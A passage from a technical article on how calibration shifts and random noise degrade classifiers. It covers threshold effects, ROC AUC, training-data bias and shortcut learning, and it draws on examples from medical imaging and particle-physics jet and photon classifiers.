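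A common factor also cancels in a ratio, such as one jet's energy divided by another's, whereas independent noise of 5% on each energy gives the ratio an error of about 7%. This is the same cancellation as before, because a common factor adds the same amount to the logarithm of every energy, and the logarithm of a ratio weights the two energies' logarithms by +1 and −1, which sum to zero. The factor cancels only if both quantities share the calibration error. An error in the energy scale changes the ratio of an energy to a track length, because a different part of the detector measures the length.

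A classifier whose weights cancel a shift common to two features can still amplify an error in just one of them. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and nearly always agree. A classifier may give them weights of +5 and −5 because the small difference between their readings carries a little information about the class. Raising both readings by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged, but raising only one changes it by 0.5. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They prove that a boundary can tilt along a direction in which the nominal data hardly vary, with no loss of accuracy on those data, until very small shifts are enough to cross it. Measuring accuracy on nominal data therefore does not detect the problem. In their experiments, stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, reduced the tilt.

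### Equal movement of the score

The factor of √*d* describes how far a disturbance moves the score. To see what follows once the score has moved, let *E*(*t*) be the total error rate at threshold *t*. Raising every score by *δ* has the same effect as lowering the threshold by *δ*, so for small *δ* the error becomes approximately

*E*(*t*) − *δE*′(*t*) + ½*δ*²*E*″(*t*).

Noise gives each score a different displacement, with mean zero and standard deviation *τ*. The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

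*E*(*t*) + ½*τ*²*E*″(*t*).

If the threshold minimises the total error, *E*′(*t*) is zero, so a shift and a spread of equal size raise the total error by the same amount.

In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh derived the expected increase in error rate for a classifier whose boundary is slightly misplaced. If the misplacement has mean *β* and variance *σ*², the increase is proportional to *σ*² + *β*².

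A shift and random noise can give the same mean error but different error rates for the individual classes. In the 100-feature example, a shift of only 0.01 per feature raises every score by 0.1, which equals the spread that noise of 0.1 per feature adds to the scores. Both give a mean error of 2.33%, and under the noise each class has that same error rate. Under the shift, the classifier accepts 2.87% of the background and misses 1.79% of the signal. The shift increases the accepted background by 26%, compared with 2% for the noise, but in the mean error the drop in missed signal nearly cancels this increase.

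If a measurement subtracts an expected background, a gain in signal efficiency does not compensate for a matching increase in the background that passes the decision boundary. Total error is therefore a poor summary, even when a shift and noise move the score by the same amount.

At other thresholds, a shift can lower the mean error. Suppose the user of the 100-feature classifier sets the threshold at 1 to keep the background low. Without a shift, the classifier accepts 0.13% of the background and misses 15.9% of the signal, for a mean error of 8.0%. A uniform shift of +0.1 reduces the mean error to 2.3%, because the classifier then misses only 2.3% of the signal. However, it also accepts 2.3% of the background, 17 times as much as before. A shift of −0.1 makes it miss half of the signal and raises the mean error to 25%. Whether a shift looks harmful or helpful can depend on its sign, the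 threshold and the error rate that the tester reports.

### What more data can and cannot average out

Of 10,000 background events, the 100-feature classifier with a threshold of 0 accepts about 228 under nominal conditions, 233 with noise of 0.1 and 1,587 with a shift of +0.1. The first two counts vary by about 15 from one sample to the next by chance. An analyst would not notice the five extra events from the noise, but one who knew the expected count would almost certainly notice the 1,359 extra events from the shift.

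With a million background events, the expected number accepted is 22,750 without noise or a shift, 23,291 with noise and 158,655 with the shift. The scatter of the first two counts is now about 150, or 0.65% of the count, down from 6.5%. The shift still multiplies the accepted background by seven. Noise also leaves a lasting bias, even though the random errors average to zero in the features, because spreading the scores pushes more background events over the threshold than it pulls back. That bias is only 2.4%, but in a sample of this size it exceeds the scatter.

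Particle physicists cannot reduce the noise by averaging repeated readings of an event, because each collision happens only once.

Tumer and Ghosh showed that averaging the scores of *N* classifiers with independent errors divides the variance part of the added error by *N*. The bias part shrinks only if the individual biases partly offset each other. Classifiers that use data from the same miscalibrated detector will tend to be biased in the same direction, and they also share the random noise in each event's features. The gain from averaging therefore applies to errors from training, and an ensemble should not be expected to average out the detector's own errors.

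### Why the ROC AUC can hide a shift

In the 100-feature example, the shift of +0.1 multiplies the accepted background by seven but leaves the AUC at 0.9977. The shift raises every score by exactly 1, so the order of the events stays the same, and raising the threshold from 0 to 1 would restore the original error rates. The small loss from noise is permanent because noise changes the order of some events, which no new threshold can undo. The noise would therefore seem more harmful than the shift if the AUC were the only measure.

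Adding a fixed amount to each feature does not change a linear classifier's AUC, even if the amounts differ in sign. Multiplying all features by the same positive factor also leaves the AUC unchanged, because it scales all scores equally. Scaling some features up and others down can lower the AUC, because it changes their relative weight. In nonlinear classifiers, even a uniform shift usually changes some scores more than others, so the AUC reflects part of the loss in performance.

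In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to detect tumours in mammograms from breast cancer screening. They set the threshold on images from one make of scanner so that sensitivity (the share of cancers found) equalled specificity (the share of healthy images correctly cleared), then applied the network to images from three other makes. The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold changed substantially.

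The team also reported Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On one of the new scanners, the index was 0.30. It rose to 0.65 after the team rescaled the scores to match the distribution from the original scanner. This correction needs no diagnoses, and about 250 screening cases were enough. On the other two scanners, the index was about 0.60 and 0.64 both before and after the correction, even though the balance between sensitivity and specificity had moved. The calculation for small shifts predicts this. The index equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so near the best threshold it barely changes when the scores move slightly.

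The new scanners were also used on different patients, and the one with the lowest index was in another country, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the equipment. In a separate simulation, Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened the images from a single scanner, as a software update might. This alone changed the balance suddenly and substantially.

### Curved boundaries

Most modern classifiers are nonlinear and have curved decision boundaries. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of √*d* still holds if the boundary is flat enough. The shortest disturbance that changes an event's class has total length *r*, the distance from the event to the boundary. Only about 1/√*d* of the length of a disturbance in a random direction points towards the boundary, so it typically needs a total length of about √*d* · *r* to change the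 class. In the 100-feature example, an average background event is 2 units from the boundary, and raising each feature by 0.2 is enough to reach it. In a random direction, the event would have to travel about 20 units, or 2 per feature.

Fawzi and colleagues also analysed a mixture of random and worst-case disturbances, in which they draw *m* directions at random and then look for the most harmful combination of them. The length needed to cross the boundary falls to about √(*d*/*m*) · *r*. If *m* is 1% of *d*, the factor is 10, however many features there are. Calibration errors loosely resemble this intermediate case, since a limited number of uncertain quantities, such as the 23 or 30 terms in the reduced descriptions of the ATLAS jet energy scale, can combine in many ways. However, physics rather than chance determines those directions, and they may line up with the classifier's weights.

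For linear classifiers, the theorem holds with high probability, and when *m* is at least 250, the true length is typically within about 15% of the estimate. For a single random direction, the guaranteed range with the same settings is much wider, from about 0.3 to 33 times √*d* · *r*, because a random direction can be nearly parallel to the boundary.

For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem needs a smooth boundary with limited curvature. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. If *R* is the radius of the largest ball that fits at the most sharply curved point, the condition is

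*R* ≥ 5*ζ* · *r* · *d*/*m*,

where *ζ* is a constant close to 1 for large *m*. With *d*/*m* = 100, the radius has to be at least about 500 times the event's distance from the boundary. The reason is geometric. A mostly random disturbance travels a long way sideways before it reaches the boundary, about √(*d*/*m*) · *r*. Over a sideways distance *L*, a boundary of radius *R* bends by about *L*²/(2*R*). The flat picture works only if this bend is small compared with *r*. With more than two classes, the condition applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes. It does not have to hold at the junctions where several classes meet, which can be sharp corners even for linear classifiers.

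The team tested the prediction on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each. They divided the measured length by √(*d*/*m*) · *r*, so a perfect prediction would give 1. With *m* at 1% of *d*, the averages ranged from 1.04 to 1.10. This is strong evidence for the formula but only indirect evidence for the curvature condition, because the team could not measure the curvature that the theorem uses. They instead inspected two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat away from the junctions.

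When the decision boundary is strongly curved, random noise can do as much harm as a uniform shift. For example, a fault detector might receive 100 independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, add up their squares and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds 124. Its decision boundary is a sphere, and under nominal conditions it gives a false alarm for 5% of events. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per feature adds 25 to the sum on average, because positive and negative errors both increase the average square. This raises the false alarm rate to about 50%. A uniform shift of 0.5 also adds 25 on average and has almost the same effect. In the linear example, noise of 0.5 would raise the error only from 2.3% to 3.7%.

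A curved boundary can also make shifts more dangerous than a flat one would. Suppose an event is 2 units from a boundary that bends around it in a circle of radius 10. A shift parallel to the nearest part of the boundary would be harmless if the boundary were flat, but here the event crosses it after moving 6 units in either direction. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) applies this idea to a single fixed change added to every image, which is a systematic shift in the sense used here. It finds that the boundaries of deep networks bend towards many different images along the same directions, and proves that such shared directions allow very small fixed changes to alter the class of most images.

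*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) shows why random noise and carefully chosen shifts can give different impressions of the same network. The researchers searched for the closest boundary points around small colour photographs, each time in a direction perpendicular to all earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly across up to 50 such directions, so a network can be sensitive to many different shifts. The boundary was also more strongly curved within the space of these directions than in randomly chosen ones, so random noise mostly meets its flatter parts.

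Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others at every boundary point they examined. In ordinarily trained networks, it bends away on average. Because the bend varies with direction, average curvature is a poor guide to how a network responds to one particular shift, and the boundary could still bend strongly towards many images in a few shared directions. Training on deliberately disturbed images moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training had a much larger effect than the choice of network architecture.

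## When the training data carry the shift

When the training data are shifted, the classifier learns a decision boundary in the wrong place, and correctly measured events then fall on the wrong side of it. A shift that arises after training moves the data but leaves the boundary unchanged.

Suppose the 100-feature classifier is trained on events whose features all read 0.1 too high, in both classes. The average training scores are then +3 for signal and −1 for background, instead of +2 and −2. If both classes are equally common, a learner that minimises its training errors sets the threshold halfway between these averages, at 1. The weights stay equal, because the shift does not change the difference between the classes in any feature.

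*Transfer learning via Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2025) gives a general formula for the error rate of a linear classifier on two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ. With a threshold *t*, the classifier misses a fraction

Φ(−(*w*·*μ*<sub>+</sub> − *t*) / √(*w*<sup>T</sup>Σ*w*))

of the signal and accepts a fraction

Φ((*w*·*μ*<sub>−</sub> − *t*) / √(*w*<sup>T</sup>Σ*w*))

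of the background. Here *μ*<sub>+</sub> and *μ*<sub>−</sub> are the class means, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. In the example, the square root is 1, so a threshold of 1 misses Φ(−(2 − 1)) = Φ(−1), or 15.9%, of the signal. The table gives the results on correctly calibrated test data.

| Disturbance in the training data | Learned threshold | Signal missed | Background accepted | Mean error |
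|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| Both classes shifted by +0.1 | 1 | 15.87% | 0.13% | 8.00% |
| Only signal shifted by +0.1 | 0.5 | 6.68% | 0.62% | 3.65% |
| Equal noise in both classes | 0 | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% |

A shift of +0.1 in both training classes produces the same errors as training on unshifted data followed by a shift of −0.1 in use, because only the difference between the shift in training and the shift in use matters. If the detector still reads 0.1 too high in use, the shift causes no extra errors.

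Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, found the same for medical risk models. They simulated 432 combinations of measurement error in the training and test data. When both data sets had the same kind and amount of error, performance carried over to the test data. When the test data had an additional constant offset, the predicted risks were too high, but the AUC did not change.

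A test on held-out events from the same shifted source would not reveal the problem, because the error would be 2.28%, the same as for correct data.

### Shifts in one class only

The training classes often come from different sources. For example, the signal may come from a simulation whose energy scale is too high, and the background from real events. If only the signal sample is shifted up by 0.1, the average training scores are +3 and −2, and the threshold moves to 0.5.

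Held-out events from these sources make the classifier look better than it is. The classes appear further apart than they are, so the measured error is 0.62%, while the error in use is 3.65%. No classifier can get below 2.28% on correct data. Luijken and colleagues call this kind of disturbance differential measurement error and show with formulas that it can raise the apparent AUC. One of their examples is recall bias, in which people who have fallen ill remember earlier health problems better than people who have not.

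A shift in one class can also change the weights. Suppose the signal sample reads 0.1 too high in 50 features and 0.1 too low in the other 50. This shift would not affect the equal-weight classifier if it appeared only after training, but in the training signal it makes the first 50 features look more informative than the others. Because the learner adjusts its weights to fit whatever separates the training classes, it gives those features five-thirds of the weight of the rest, and the mean error on correct data rises to 2.7%.

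In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added random patterns to training photographs, changing each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range. The network still learned to classify clean images when every training image had its own pattern, but when all images of a class shared one pattern, it learned the patterns instead of the content. Stopping training early avoided much of the damage, because the network learned some real content first.

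In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) measured the result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained with one random pattern per class classified 100% of new images correctly if they carried the patterns, but only 10.5% of clean images, about as good as guessing. A linear classifier that used the patterns as weights classified 49,963 of the 50,000 training images correctly, whereas the best linear classifier for the clean images gets only about 47% right. Zhu and colleagues also proved that such patterns make the classes linearly separable if the images are large enough. At this pattern strength, however, the proof applies only to images with at least roughly 250,000 values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, so the evidence for small images comes from the experiment.

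### Noise in the training data

Random noise does not change the average training scores. If it is equally strong in both classes and all features, the threshold stays at 0. With enough training events, the error on clean data stays at 2.28% even when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per feature, ten times the size of the shift. The same noise in the signal sample alone moves the threshold, but only to −0.22.

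Equal noise moves the predicted probabilities closer to 50%. This matters to a user who accepts only events with a signal probability above 80%. In the 100-feature example, that threshold corresponds to a score of 0.35 after clean training and 0.69 after training with noise of 1 per feature, and the share of signal missed rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. Luijken and colleagues observed this effect when the training data were noisier than the test data. In one set of their simulations, the AUC rose from 0.66 in training to 0.75 in testing, but the predicted differences in log-odds between patients were only about a third as large as they should have been.

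Noise that affects some features more than others also changes their relative weights. For example, suppose two independent features have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and means of +1.41 for signal and −1.41 for background. With equal weights, the classifier misclassifies 2.3% of events. The best weight for a feature is proportional to the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. If noise with a variance of 1 is added to the second feature in the training data only, that feature's variance doubles and its weight halves, which raises the error on clean data to 2.9%. The result is the same if the noise affects 50 of the 100 features in the original example.

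Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem, and the loss of weight *attenuation*. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives the factor by which random error reduces the slope of a straight-line fit with one input:

*σ*<sub>x</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>e</sub>²),

where *σ*<sub>x</sub>² is the variance of the true values and *σ*<sub>e</sub>² that of the errors. In the two-feature classifier, the variance within each class takes the place of *σ*<sub>x</sub>², which gives a factor of one half. For logistic regression in general, the factor is only an approximation, which works when the error is small or the input has a modest effect.

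Whether the smaller weight is a mistake depends on the data the classifier will receive. If the second feature is as noisy in use as it was in training, halving its weight gives an error of 4.2%, compared with 5.1% for equal weights. *Minimax fast rates for discriminant analysis with errors in variables* (2012) accordingly treats classifying clean inputs after training on noisy data as a separate problem from classifying noisy inputs.

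When features are correlated, noise in one of them can also increase the weight of another. In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) added noise to the records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease and estimated how strongly systolic blood pressure predicts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular death. Noise in blood pressure weakened the estimated relation, while noise in the ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, strengthened it. A low index predicts disease and tends to accompany high blood pressure, so when the index became less reliable, the estimate for blood pressure included some of the index's effect.

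### Noise as regularisation

Reducing weights can also improve a classifier. With limited data, a flexible model tends to fit accidental details of the training events, and adding fresh noise to the inputs on each pass makes this harder. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the noise acts like a penalty on steep functions. For a loss *E* that sums squared errors, training with noise of variance *η*² in each input is equivalent to minimising

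*E* + (*η*²/2) ∫ Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> (∂*y*<sub>k</sub>/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>)² *p*(*x*) d*x*,

where *y*<sub>k</sub> are the network's outputs, *x*<sub>i</sub> its inputs and *p*(*x*) the density of the data. To derive this, Bishop expanded the outputs in powers of the noise. The terms proportional to the noise average to zero, while the squared terms remain. One of them contains second derivatives, but it vanishes at the minimum, where the output for each input already matches the average target, apart from corrections of order *η*².

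The result requires noise that is small, has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated between inputs. It also requires a large data set and a model flexible enough to reach the average target. For the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, Bishop obtained a similar penalty in which each squared slope is divided by *y*<sub>k</sub>(1 − *y*<sub>k</sub>). *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) finds that Gaussian noise acts as both a weighted penalty on squared weights and a change to the activation function, the nonlinear step in a network.

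In a linear least-squares fit with one input, Bishop's penalty shrinks the weight by exactly the attenuation factor. Attenuation and regularisation are therefore the same effect, which helps if the original weight was too large and harms otherwise. It helps with the two redundant sensors weighted +5 and −5. Independent noise of 0.1 on each would spread the score by 0.7, so training with such noise favours smaller weights.

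A constant shift has a nonzero mean, so it does not meet Bishop's conditions. If every training input moves by the same amount, a flexible model learns the correct function displaced by that amount, with no smoothing. Training on deliberately shifted samples can still protect against shifts if the shifts vary during training.

### Learning the instrument instead of the class

If the training classes come from different instruments, or from the same instrument at different times, a classifier can learn to recognise the recording conditions. Suppose the 100-feature detector also records its own temperature, which has a standard deviation of 1 and carries no information about the class. The operators happened to record the training signal on warmer days, when the temperature averaged 4 units higher. The best linear classifier for these data gives temperature ten times the weight of any other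 feature and has a held-out error of only 0.23%. When it is used at the temperature of the background sample, it misses half of the signal. A new threshold can only partly correct this, because variations in temperature add noise to the score. The mean error is still at least 7.9%, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that ignores temperature.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On new images from both institutions combined, the AUC was 0.931, but it was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set, because about nine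 in ten pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and four in five of the others from NIH. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of these images. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image indicated the hospital, but so did many other regions.

The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. This is no worse than its results within each of the original hospitals, so the drop from 0.931 comes mostly from losing the hospital cue. To test whether the cue also does harm, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

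| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gain on the original hospitals is clear, but the loss in Indiana is less certain because that data set had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals overlap. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how readily they labelled images as pneumonia, so the equipment was only one of several possible cues.

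Later studies found similar problems in X-rays and tissue images. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that COVID-19 classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Foundation models are large pretrained networks that others adapt to specific tasks, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them designed for microscope images of tissue. The medical centre was easier to predict from their output than the cancer type, and classifiers built on them tended to confuse cancer types from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a comparison of 20 such models found none fully robust, and that standardising the stain colours and correcting for the centre did not eliminate the losses. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation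 Models* (2026) also finds no uniformly robust model, since staining or scanning outweighs the biology for some images even in the better ones.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a network can encode the scanner without relying on it for a diagnosis. One method in that review reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

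Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested directly whether disease classifiers rely on differences between scanners. Photoacoustic scanners send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting ultrasound. The team used images of 142 healthy people and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, taken with two scanners of the same model. Even after corrections for known faults, a network could identify the scanner perfectly. The team then trained disease classifiers on subsets of the data in which the correlation between scanner and disease varied. With no correlation, the error rates on the two scanners did not differ notably. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, and at 1 the classifiers relied entirely on the scanner. The disease was much harder to recognise than the scanner, with an AUC of about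 0.77, so a weak correlation might do less harm when the disease is easier to recognise. The scanners were also different versions of the model, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

Drift in a single instrument can have the same effect. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, re-examined recordings of ten gases that at least 17 publications had used to test gas classifiers. The original experimenters had measured the gases in separate batches over 16 months, while the sensors drifted. A linear classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of a recording, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the wind tunnel.

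Subtracting each sensor's starting value removed the slow drift between batches, but faster drift within each recording still let a classifier identify the gas before its release. Dennler and colleagues then selected three gases measured close together in time and the sensors that drifted least. After the same subtraction, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas arrived, then rose to just over 60%. Accuracy may have been lower than before partly because the selected sensors were less exposed to the gas. The team recommends measuring gases in random order so that the drift does not follow the class.

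## Direct comparisons on particle-physics classifiers

Several groups have tested particle-physics classifiers with noise, shifts or both, and their results conflict. Yang et al. and Frid and Barak found noise more harmful than a uniform shift, while a study of top-quark jets at ATLAS found the reverse. All of these groups trained on nominal simulated events and altered only the test events. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured the harm.

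### Two tests in which noise was worse

Yang and colleagues applied their five recipes to an artificial neural network and to boosted decision trees, both trained to pick out one type of electron-neutrino collision in MiniBooNE. A decision tree sorts events by a series of cuts on single features. Boosting trains hundreds of trees in sequence, each time giving more weight to the events that earlier trees misclassified. The team trained each classifier ten times, on separate samples of 5,000 signal and 10,000 background events, and tested it on 54,200 signal and 146,600 background events.

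They compare the classifiers by background efficiency at a chosen signal efficiency. On nominal data, at a signal efficiency of 50%, the network accepted 0.89% of the background and the trees 0.59%. At 90%, the network accepted 4.6% and the trees 4.1%.

Gaussian smearing of up to 5% typically worsened the network's performance by 7 to 16% and the trees' by 5 to 12%. Smearing of 10% worsened the network's performance by 37 to 62% and the trees' by 19 to 57%. The network's losses were larger at higher signal efficiencies. If the percentages refer to the accepted background, 10% smearing raised the network's background efficiency at 90% signal efficiency from 4.6% to about 7.5%. If the smaller losses refer to the 5% setting, doubling the noise multiplied the loss by roughly four to five. This is close to the fourfold increase expected for small noise, whose effect grows with the square of its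 size.

By contrast, both classifiers stayed "reasonably stable" under uniform shifts of up to 10% in either direction. Yang and colleagues plot the results of the mixed shift but give no numbers for it and do not discuss it separately. This is unfortunate, because the mixed shift is the only one of their systematic shifts that changes the ratios between features. They repeated the whole analysis with a different set of 30 features and found mostly similar results, although the new features separated signal from background only about half as well.

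Frid and Barak trained a neural network to tell single photons from neutral pions. A neutral pion nearly always decays into two photons, which can be so close together that their showers overlap in the calorimeter. The network receives the energies of the calorimeter cells around the shower as a small image. The test sample contained 341,370 photons and 3.3 million pions with energies between 10 and 100 GeV.

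The results depend on a *turn-on curve*, which shows the signal efficiency at each photon energy when 0.1% of all pions pass the threshold. Energy here strictly means momentum transverse to the beam. *E90* is the energy at which the curve reaches 90%, so a lower value is better. Frid and Barak also report an "AUC", which is the area under the turn-on curve, expressed as the average signal efficiency between 10 and 100 GeV. An AUC of 45.5% therefore means that the network accepts 45.5% of photons, averaged over that energy range, although a ROC AUC of 45.5% would be worse than guessing.

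The table gives results for the standard network and two modified versions. One is trained with soft labels, which mark pions whose photons are very close together as partly signal. The other has an extra output that estimates the angle between a pion's two photons.

| Disturbance | Standard: E90 (GeV) | Standard: area (%) | Soft labels: E90 (GeV) | Extra output: E90 (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
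| None | 79.3 | 45.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| All energies −10% | 79.4 | 45.3 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| All energies −5% | 79.3 | 45.4 | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| All energies +5% | 80.4 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| All energies +10% | 84.2 | 45.2 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Noise of 10 MeV per cell | 83.6 | 45.0 | 74.6 | 75.7 |
| Noise of 20 MeV per cell | 89.4 | 42.6 | 78.5 | 85.8 |

Adding 20 MeV of noise raises the standard network's E90 by 10.1 GeV, compared with 4.9 GeV for a +10% shift and 0.1 GeV for a −10% shift. The same noise is also the most harmful disturbance for both modified networks.

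Shifts of +10% and −10% have very different effects on E90 but reduce the area by similar amounts, 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. E90 depends on a single point of the curve. If the efficiency near that point rises by only 0.2 percentage points per GeV, losing one percentage point of efficiency moves E90 by 5 GeV. The area is therefore the steadier measure, and it gives the same ranking, with 20 MeV of noise lowering the standard network's area by 2.9 percentage points, roughly ten times as much as the worst shift.

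The differences between the three networks are less certain. Frid and Barak report one training run per version, all from the same random starting weights. Lowering the maximum soft label from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the nominal E90 from 74.0 to 90.0 GeV, so training details can affect E90 more than any disturbance in the table.

### A test with sizes taken from calibration

In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024), the ATLAS Collaboration tested six networks that identify jets from top quarks. A fast-moving top quark produces one broad jet with three cores, which distinguishes it from the jets of light quarks and gluons. The collaboration trained the networks on about 9 million simulated jets and tested them on 3.8 million. Five of the networks use the individual particles in each jet, about 200 numbers per jet on average.

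The collaboration took the size of each disturbance from calibration data. For isolated charged particles, the tracker measures the momentum and the calorimeter measures the energy, so the ratio of the two is a check on the calorimeter. The collaboration set the size of the energy shift from the difference between the average ratios in real and simulated data, and the amount of extra Gaussian noise on the energies from the difference between the spreads. It set the noise on the angles from a similar comparison of positions.

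The collaboration measured background rejection, the inverse of the background efficiency, at a signal efficiency of 50%. It reports detailed results for two networks. An energy flow network, which gives little weight to low-momentum particles, accepts one background jet in 24. ParticleNet, the most accurate of the six, accepts one in 156. In every range of jet momentum, the energy shift changed both networks' background rejection more than either kind of calorimeter noise did.

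This ranking compares shifts and noise at their likely sizes, not at equal percentages, so the networks might still tolerate a 5% shift better than 5% noise. The nominal simulation already includes the calorimeter's resolution, so the added noise covers only the possible error in the simulated resolution.

Both were small compared with the uncertainty in simulating how quarks and gluons turn into jets. The ATLAS Collaboration made several simplifying assumptions about the detector and intends the uncertainties only for comparing networks. With one exception, the networks that rejected more background had larger total uncertainties.

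### Uniform and worst-case shifts on one network

Stein and colleagues tested a jet classifier with noise, uniform shifts and gradient-sign perturbations. They used 11.5 million simulated jets, a fifth of them for testing. The network has 184 inputs and five hidden layers, and it assigns each jet scores for bottom, charm and light quarks (gluons count as light). Their AUC is the standard area under the ROC curve.

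For a classifier that separates bottom jets from light jets, a gradient-sign perturbation of at most 0.05 standard deviations per feature lowered the AUC from 0.946 to 0.883. At a threshold that accepts 1% of light jets, the signal efficiency fell from 73% to 60%. The distributions of the individual features changed only slightly, within the 10 to 20% by which simulation and real data typically disagree, so a physicist who checked the features one by one would probably have missed the problem.

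The uniform shifts did less harm, even though they moved features by at least as much. Direction therefore mattered more than size, since a gradient-sign perturbation moves signal and background towards each other. Stein and colleagues illustrate this with the impact parameter, which measures how far from the collision point a track passes. It tends to be positive in bottom jets because particles containing a bottom quark travel a short distance before they decay. With a perturbation of 0.1, light jets mostly moved to positive values and bottom jets to negative ones.

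Stein and colleagues did not match the size of the noise to that of the uniform shifts. For a value equal to the feature's standard deviation, the noise has an RMS of about 0.23 standard deviations, even with each change capped at 25% of the original value. This is more than four times the smallest uniform shift of 0.05. They show the AUC under both disturbances only as plotted curves.

The team then trained a second network of the same design on jets with a gradient-sign perturbation of 0.01, which they recalculated at every training step. This *adversarial training* cost almost nothing on nominal data. The AUC for bottom against light jets was again 0.946, and for charm against light jets it was 0.757 instead of 0.759. The second network was more robust to all three disturbances:

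- A gradient-sign perturbation of 0.05, calculated separately for each network, reduced the performance for charm against light jets by 21% in the first network and 8.2% in the second.
- Gaussian noise reduced the second network's AUC by about half as much as the first's.
- Under uniform shifts, the second network kept the higher performance in both directions.

Over successive passes through the data, ordinary training raised the first network's AUC on nominal jets but lowered it on perturbed jets. A user who picks the version with the best nominal AUC may therefore pick one of the least robust.

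### Noise that moves scores but not the ranking

Brown and colleagues tested only noise, first on autoencoders and then on supervised classifiers. An autoencoder learns to compress background events, and an event it compresses badly gets a high score as a possible signal. The team compared two conventional autoencoders with two that run on a simulated quantum computer. A small network condensed each event's 57 inputs to eight numbers before they reached the autoencoders.

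Smearing the momenta changed the scores of all four models. The average squared change grew with the noise, and under strong noise it was largest for the conventional models. The ROC AUC nevertheless stayed roughly constant. Brown and colleagues measured it for a hypothetical particle that decays into four leptons. The nominal values were 83.7% for the better conventional autoencoder and about 75% for the two quantum ones.

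They explain this by noting that the AUC does not change when all scores undergo the same order-preserving transformation. That can be only part of the explanation, because independent noise moves each event's score by a different amount. The AUC also stays nearly constant if the random changes are small compared with the spread of scores within each class.

Neither measure gives the number of background events that pass a fixed threshold, which is what matters for a trigger. The team takes a background efficiency of 1 in 100,000 as typical for a trigger. At that efficiency, only about 8 of the 800,000 background events in the smearing test would pass, and chance alone would change such a count by about a third. Measuring the effect of noise on the trigger rate would take a much larger sample.

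The supervised classifiers had to separate simulated supersymmetric events (signs of hypothetical new particles) from background using seven features. On this task, noise did lower the AUC of the two best models.

| Classifier | Nominal ROC AUC | As the noise increases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47.9% | Nearly constant |
| Quantum, one layer | 65.5% | Nearly constant |
| Conventional neural network | 74.3% | Falls steadily |
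| Quantum, four layers | 75.5% | Stable at first, then falls |

The linear classifier's stability means little because its ranking was already no better than guessing. The four-layer quantum classifier kept the highest AUC under strong noise, but it trained on 1,000 events and the conventional network on a million, so the difference in robustness may not come from the quantum design. Brown and colleagues checked the effect of training-set size for the autoencoders by training all models on 500 events, and the conventional model's scores still changed more. They do not report the same check for the supervised classifiers.

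### Why the results conflict

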